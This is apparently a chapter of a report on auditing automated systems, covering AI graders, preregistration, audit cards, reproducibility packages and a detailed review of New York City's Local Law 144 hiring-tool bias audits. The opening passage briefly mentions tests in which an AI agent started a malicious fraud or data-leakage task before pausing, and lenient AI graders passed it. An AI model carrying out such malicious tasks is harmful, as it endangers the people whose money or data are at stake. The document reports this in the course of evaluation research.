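Two teams can mark the same reply differently if they use different AI graders, and even teams that use the same grader may agree on the wrong mark. In the tests of fraud and data leakage by Seah and colleagues, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders tended to be too lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure.

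The remedy is to have people score a random sample of answers, including ones the AI grader passed, without seeing its marks. Kelly and colleagues used one model to mark all the answers and another, Claude Fable 5.2, to check the failures. The second model judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be right or defensible. Because this check covered only the failures, it could not find wrong answers that the first model had accepted.

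Agreement between two AI graders is weaker evidence than agreement between an AI grader and people. Kelly and colleagues also had two models sort wrong answers by cause. The models agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.81. This kappa is higher than the transparency index's, even though the percentage is lower, because graders choosing among many causes would agree by chance only about 16% of the time. The researchers spot-checked the labels but did not have human annotators validate them, so they may have missed mistakes that both models made.

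Developers can also update an AI grader, so the audit file should record its version and instructions. The file should also record whether the grader tends to be too lenient or too strict, since graders with opposite tendencies can have the same kappa.

### Choices made after seeing the results

An auditor who tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An organisation that wants to pass can report only the measure that makes it look best. To prevent both, the auditor registers a dated protocol with an independent body before testing. The protocol specifies the criteria, sample size, main measure, marking rules and what result would count as a failure. If the organisation could use the protocol to prepare for the test, the body can keep it sealed until the audit is over.

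Auditors can still follow up unexpected results after registering their plans. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Zhang and Chu show how to do this openly by labeling each analysis as specified before any run, planned after early results but before a later stage, or exploratory. Readers can then give less weight to patterns the researchers noticed only afterwards.

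The order of the work also matters, because an analyst who sees the results first might search for faults only if the answer is unwelcome. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI agents reanalyse published research under many different analytical choices. The agents must first reproduce the published figures to within 15% and give a reasoned verdict on every choice they have proposed, and serious faults in their code must be fixed. Across ten assessments, reviewers recorded five faults serious enough to block the work and 41 other major ones, all of which were resolved or ruled on before anyone read the results.

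### Audit cards and other templates

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the circumstances behind an audit. They drew up the template from 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. They also scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how fully each covered the card's contents:

| Part of the card | What to report | Average score out of 2 |
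|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Why the auditors chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to reflect real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence can't support | 1.30 |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and when its findings expire | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
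| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and how they were paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

The overall average was 0.86. The reports contained the least information about who chose and paid the auditors. Four reports from Google DeepMind had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's practice could vary greatly between reports.

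The scores don't measure the quality of the evaluations. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Many of the reports were also developers' own papers on their models, so the averages don't fairly represent independent audits. Recent agreements with evaluators inside companies may have improved reporting on access.

Other templates, such as STREAM for chemical and biological risks, cover particular kinds of test. Zhang and Chu propose one for fairness audits. The auditor lists the acceptable numerical settings before scoring, then reports whether the verdict changes between them. A template can show why two teams disagreed, but a team also needs the materials to redo the work.

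### What to hand to a second team

A minimum package for the chatbot audit would contain:

1. The registered protocol, with every later change dated and explained.
2. The criteria, the worked examples, and a record of how the scorers settled borderline cases.
3. The versions of the model and the office's system prompt, the dates of testing, and all settings.
4. The questions, and an account of how the team collected and selected them.
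5. The code and a list of the software versions it needs.
6. Every reply, including errors, refusals and abandoned runs.
7. Each scorer's original marks, and the version and instructions of any AI grader.
8. The access, number of queries and computing power available, since Goyal and colleagues found that all three can affect an audit's accuracy.
9. A completed audit card.

If the replies contain personal data, the office may have to let the second team read them on its premises instead of sending copies.

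Someone outside the first team should try to reproduce the main figure before the handover. *ReproBridge* (2026) suggests how much good preparation can help. In that study, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce 1,029 results from machine-learning research. It succeeded with 72% to 74% of them using the code as originally released, and 92% to 94% using a better-prepared version.

With the original code, the model produced 805 matching figures, but one AI auditor rejected 63 of them and another rejected 41. A matching number is therefore not enough, and a second team should also record how it obtained the number.

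When a new team repeats an audit, it is better to hand over the audit materials in two parts. The team first receives the criteria and the system details, and sees the original replies, marks and results only after submitting its own. Seah and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping the AI graders' verdicts off the main sheet that human annotators used.

### Publishing tests without spoiling them

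Publishing the questions makes a test easy to repeat, but they may then end up in a model's training data. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing 112 of their 544 tasks and keeping the rest private. Models rank in almost the same order on the public tasks as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97. However, the full set includes the public tasks, and the researchers chose those tasks partly because they separated the models well. The agreement could weaken once developers train on the public tasks.

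Private questions still reach the developer's computers whenever someone tests a model through its ordinary programming interface. For important findings, an auditor could publish the method for collecting questions and have each team collect new ones. The auditor could release the old questions after the audit so anyone can check the original work. This costs more than reusing a fixed set, and some of the difference between teams' results will come from the questions. In the benefits office, a few hundred new questions from claimants would probably be worth the expense, because they would also reflect what people currently ask.

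### When every team makes the same mistake

Uniform methods make results easier to compare, but they can make every team repeat the same error. The five DNA audits that Jin and colleagues examined all tested accuracy only on single-person samples, even though the software is mainly used on mixtures. Their agreement about accuracy was no evidence that the software was accurate on difficult samples. Similarly, if the institutes in the joint test had relied on the same lenient AI graders, they could have agreed closely on success rates that were too high.

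This is a good reason not to make every auditor use the same questions, grader and metric. But when auditors have complete freedom, the platform, the software and the details of the method can all change at once, as in the TikTok audits, and nobody can tell which change explains a new result.

A second team can deal with both problems by working in stages. It first repeats the original calculation, then reruns the test with the original method, and only then changes the questions, the grader and the metric, one at a time. If the disclosure rate stays near 92% until human graders replace the AI grader, and then falls to 85%, the team can read the replies on which the AI and human graders disagreed and decide which of them applied the criterion correctly.

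## Publishing the findings and getting them acted on

Once a second team has confirmed the findings, the auditor has to get them to someone who can act. Regulators and claimants need different information, so it makes sense to write a full report and a public summary.

### What an audit report should contain

| Item | Full report, for the regulator | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Criteria, system version, dates, and the organisations covered | The same, in plain words |
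| Access | Every request, and whether the organisation granted it | Any refusal that weakened a finding |
| Thresholds | Each pass mark, who chose it, and when | Each pass mark |
| What the auditor did not test | Every omitted criterion, with the reason | Omissions that readers might otherwise miss |
| Redactions | Ideally none | Who removed what kind of material, and which conclusions depend on it |
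| Findings | Results with their uncertainty, the evidence, and who was responsible | Results, and how many people they affect |
| Correction | The action, the responsible official, the deadline, and how the auditor will check | The deadline, and later whether the organisation met it |

The list of what the auditor did not test is easy to neglect. Someone who reads that the benefits office's letters passed an audit might assume the auditor also checked whether the fraud flags were right.

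A finding should be specific enough for someone to tell later whether the organisation has dealt with it. In the earlier trace, an engineer at the supplier lowered the threshold for a flag from 30 to 25 without a manager's approval. The report might read:

> From 2 March to 30 April, the office stopped 140 payments on scores above 25 but no higher than 30. No manager had approved a threshold below 30. By 30 June, the head of benefits will have caseworkers decide all 140 claims again and will write to each claimant. The auditor will check the new decisions in July.

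A recommendation to "strengthen controls over system settings" would be much easier to satisfy, because the office could write a new policy and leave the 140 claimants unpaid.

A contracted auditor usually can't impose a deadline for fixing the problems it finds, so it is better to agree on one before testing starts, when the organisation doesn't yet know how much work it is promising. The organisation should also get a fixed period to point out factual errors in the draft report. If it still disagrees with a finding, the auditor can publish the organisation's reply next to it.

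### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when a law requires audits but omits much of what the table above lists. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

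The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main calculation. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from another. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the second group's impact ratio is

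0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

A ratio of 0.70 falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's question-and-answer document *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that an employer does not have to take any specific action because of the results. In one example in the agency's rule, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, which the agency does not comment on. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might be breaching federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws.

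The ratio also doesn't show how many people it is based on. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference between 30% and 21% is just significant at the 5% level (*z* is about 2.1), and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. With 100 in each group, the ratio would still be 0.70, but *z* would be about 1.5 and the difference could easily be due to chance. A report should therefore give the interval as well as the ratio. The city requires the number of applicants, so a reader who knows some statistics can calculate the interval.

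### What an impact ratio can miss

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The city requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason but doesn't allow them to guess the missing information. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much these people could matter. If *x* people are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate lies between

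selected / (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 54 of 200 from another, a reassuring ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 54/250, or 21.6%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the auditor also reported that the tool had selected 15 of the 50, at most 35 rejected applicants could be added to the second group, and the same calculation would give a ratio no lower than 0.77. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to report how many of these applicants were selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future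 laws require it.

In the published audits the researchers examined, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing applicants, though it is unlikely that all of those applicants belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a report that gives each ratio as a single number.

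An audit of a tool that scores applicants can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while the employer may interview only the top few. Suppose two groups have 200 applicants each, and 100 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 40 highest scorers, 30 from the first group and 10 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

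An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The result may describe the tool's average effect across those employers fairly well but reveal little about its effect at the employer that posted the result. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use invented test data, and the city sets no requirements for producing it. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random-number function, so the scores couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

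### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the law's results, 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents as a job seeker would, on the websites and job pages of 391 employers. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The 18 included 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as the company that sold them the tool.

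The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without success. They had more training for the search than an ordinary applicant, but they didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, for 86% of the audits, and could not tell which jobs the tool was for in 62%. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new year's at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two to see whether anything had improved.

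The two studies appear to disagree about how often audits find low ratios:

| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 13 different reports | 116 audits in 44 reports |
| Low results | 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 | 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8 |

Much of the difference could come from what they counted. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in the same audits, which would lower that figure, so the later sample may also contain worse results. An employer could truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios were above 0.8 even if one group fared badly.

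Employers omitted 20% of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, because the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. The rule makes statistical sense, since a ratio based on 17 people means little. But the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves if the employer complies.

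### Why an employer's silence is uninformative

Nobody outside the other 373 employers can know whether they broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives its score a weight of 40%, and an interview and work experience 30% each. The other gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and experience 33%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the software may reject the same people at both.

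Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, usually without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it where hardly anyone would look. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wrote to the employers for the researchers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

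The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many employers use tools covered by the law. Of the 267 employers in the sample with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. If 20% of the 267 used covered tools, about 53 should have posted a report and roughly a quarter of those did. If 80% used them, the compliance rate would be below 7%. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered, so even a published report doesn't prove that the law applies.

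Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. In related interviews, several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law, then declined to publish the audit. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

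A law could require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered tool. A missing filing would then reveal a violation, and a false statement would be a breach that a regulator could investigate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public repository where employers must register an audit before using a tool. Registration would stop employers from quietly replacing old reports, but on its own it would miss those that wrongly consider themselves exempt.

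### The city's enforcement record

In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner told a city council committee that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

Complaints about hiring tools may not be reaching New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). In the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer used one.

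The Comptroller's staff then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has proved the potential breaches, and some companies may account for more than one. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DCWP had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

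The agency took the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. Those lists included only employers that had already posted something, so the sample would have missed any employer that ignored the law completely.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for breaches that no one had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to commit to investigating all the potential breaches the Comptroller's staff had found. It argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the agency's complaint system lost most test complaints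 and the agency did not look for other evidence.

DCWP may since have become more willing to act. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency also has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale expects more scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The agency could reasonably start with the 17 potential breaches.

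### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, an auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and almost all the employers with reports for both 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor both times. An auditor in such a small market has good reason to avoid becoming known for unfavorable findings.

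Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and others (2013) with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

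The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the assignment or the rechecking mattered most. Measuring smoke again is also easier than establishing whether a hiring tool is fair. But a regulator could easily copy all three changes by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors from a pool and repeating a sample of their calculations. This would also prevent "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors until one gives it the answer it wants.

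The same problem arises with the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord and those that frontier developers in Illinois must commission. A central pool of these auditors would be harder to set up, because few organisations can assess the most capable models and some of those already have ties to the companies.

### Accredited firms, non-profits and public auditors

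Accreditation means that an outside body checks an auditor's competence, procedures and independence, and can withdraw its approval. It gives companies and regulators a way to reject unqualified auditors, and accredited firms can hire enough staff to carry out many audits on a schedule. The chief executive of Schellman has argued for accredited firms, but Schellman sells such services and would benefit if laws required them. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from people who wouldn't profit from it.

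An accredited firm can also follow a poor procedure correctly. If accreditors in New York had checked only that auditors used the city's formula, they could have approved firms whose reports omitted half of what a reader needed. Accreditors would be more useful if they redid a sample of each firm's audits and published how often the results differed.

Non-profit auditors may depend less on the companies they audit and can choose questions that no client would pay for. Much of what is known about Local Law 144 comes from a university and a civil-liberties organisation. But the search by Gerchick and colleagues alone took hundreds of hours, and few donors will fund such work every year for every employer. A non-profit that needs a company's continued cooperation may also hesitate to offend it.

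A public auditor can have legal powers and doesn't need to please a client, but it isn't necessarily skilled at auditing. DCWP and the Comptroller, both public bodies, reached very different results when they reviewed the same 32 companies. The Comptroller's office conducts audits routinely and had no stake in showing that the law was working.

These types of auditor could share the work. Accredited firms could do the routine annual calculations, a public body could assign the firms and recheck a sample of their work, and non-profits could investigate what the standard method leaves out. If a legislature can fund only one of these, rechecking is probably the best value, because every auditor would know that someone independent might repeat their work.

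Liability could give auditors another reason to be careful. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor over a misleading report, but DCWP's guidance makes employers responsible for having an audit done and lists no penalty for an auditor who does it badly. A rejected applicant would probably find it hard to sue the auditor, because the two have no contract and the applicant may never have seen the report. If a regulator could fine or suspend careless auditors, applicants would not need to sue. Penalties that were too severe, though, might lead small firms and non-profits to leave the work to a few large companies, and auditors might fill their reports with disclaimers.

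### Do weak audits lend false credibility?

Critics of weak audits worry about "audit washing", and Gerchick and colleagues found several claims that fit this concern. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public report didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. A third auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic information was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though clients may not have published the audits their tools failed.

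The law's term "bias audit" may add to the confusion. An applicant could reasonably think that a tool with a bias audit is free of bias, but the audit covers only sex and race, not age or disability. Some news reports in 2023 described the law as forcing companies to prove that their software was not sexist or racist.

These examples show that companies make misleading claims, but not how many applicants or regulators believe them. The disclosures also let researchers find problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. One remedy for misleading claims is to publish rules for what an auditor may conclude. For instance, the rules could let an auditor write that a tool "passed" only alongside the pass mark, the share of applicants with missing data and a list of the groups not covered. Regulators could then treat a broader claim as deceptive advertising.

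Companies that sell audits may also comment on the law. Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared more than once without explanation, all in DCI's audits. The duplicates may have an innocent explanation, because the city's rule allows employers to pool their data. DLA Piper gives the same main figures for the Comptroller's audit, though it also has clients to advise. It also describes a right for applicants to "opt out" of automated assessment, but the city's rule expressly does not require employers to offer an alternative.

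### Legal protection for outside researchers

Reading reports on public websites carries little legal risk, but testing a hiring tool can mean submitting invented applications, which a website's terms may forbid. Wright and colleagues told their students not to apply for jobs, to protect them from adverse consequences. This was sensible, but it meant the study left out the notices sent to applicants.

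US law has become somewhat clearer on this. Christian Sandvig, whose work helped to start AI auditing, and other researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law because they feared prosecution for testing websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court held that breaching a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit can cost more than a university team can afford.

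In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. Companies might object that criminals would call themselves researchers, so the promise could exclude anyone who takes personal data, damages a service or publishes a dangerous flaw before the company has had time to fix it. A legal right would be more dependable, because a company can withdraw a promise when it dislikes the results.

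Protection for companies is more controversial. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour to employers that publish audits under a local law, so honest employers may expose themselves to lawsuits. Full immunity would encourage publication but could deprive rejected applicants of evidence. As a compromise, regulators could waive penalties for a short period after an employer publishes a bad result, provided that it corrects the problem and applicants keep their right to sue.

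Changes in federal policy may also make publishing less risky. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, planned to withdraw its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the laws against discrimination, so applicants could still sue.

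The impact ratio would still apply, because the city's own rule defines it. But the rule takes its sex and race categories from a federal form, the EEO-1 report, and in July 2026 EEOC (2026) proposed to end the requirement to file that form. If the requirement ends, the city would be wise to write the categories into its own rule, so that employers can't argue about which groups an audit must compare.

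### Comparing remedies

Each remedy does something different for the people whom a system has harmed:

| Remedy | Effect on the people affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | They can avoid or challenge the system | The organisation may hide bad results |
| Fine | No direct benefit | It may cost less than complying |
| Deadline and retest | Less harm in future | Someone has to do the retest |
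| Ban on use until corrected | Harm from the system stops | It requires a pass mark, and the replacement may be worse |
| New decision or compensation | It repairs some past harm | The organisation must be able to find everyone affected |

Local Law 144 relies on publication and fines. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 in a year. An employer that sees a 5% chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of about $27,000, and might well prefer that to publishing figures that could support a discrimination suit. Catching more breaches would probably improve compliance more than raising the maximum fine.

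DCWP can fine employers for failing to carry out an audit, publish a summary or give notice, even if their tool is fair, but not for what an audit finds. It refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A law could require employers to send the Commission any ratio below a stated level, with an explanation. Reporting a ratio wouldn't mean the tool was illegal, but a body with the power to investigate would see the result.

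A fine on the benefits office would be paid with public money and wouldn't help the 140 claimants. It would be better for the office to decide their claims again and pay them anything they are owed. A ban on the system might be justified if the office can't control its settings, but only if the office's manual process is good enough to replace it.

### Do audits change behaviour?

The best-known case in AI is the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, of software that identifies a person's gender from a photograph. It found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested the products again. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions that made fewer errors, with the largest improvement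 for darker-skinned women. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively.

The comparison suggests that publicity helped but doesn't prove it, because the auditors didn't choose the companies at random. The companies also knew which set of photographs the auditors had used, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other photographs. The result may also not apply to an audit posted as a PDF on an employer's careers page, because this audit named well-known companies and gave each a simple error rate that journalists could compare.

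There is much less evidence that Local Law 144 has changed hiring. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, didn't use them for jobs in New York City. The law affected this employer's choice, but nobody knows whether applicants benefited, because the human recruiters who did the work instead don't have to undergo bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but some used data from the same period in both years, and the reports often didn't say whether the tool had changed. A higher ratio in the second year could have come from a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

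New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The report may help a little, but it addresses a broader question than whether audits make the tools fairer. To answer the narrower question, the city could choose employers at random for a strict audit with a deadline for corrections, leave the rest under the present rules for a year, and then test both groups' tools with the same invented applicants.
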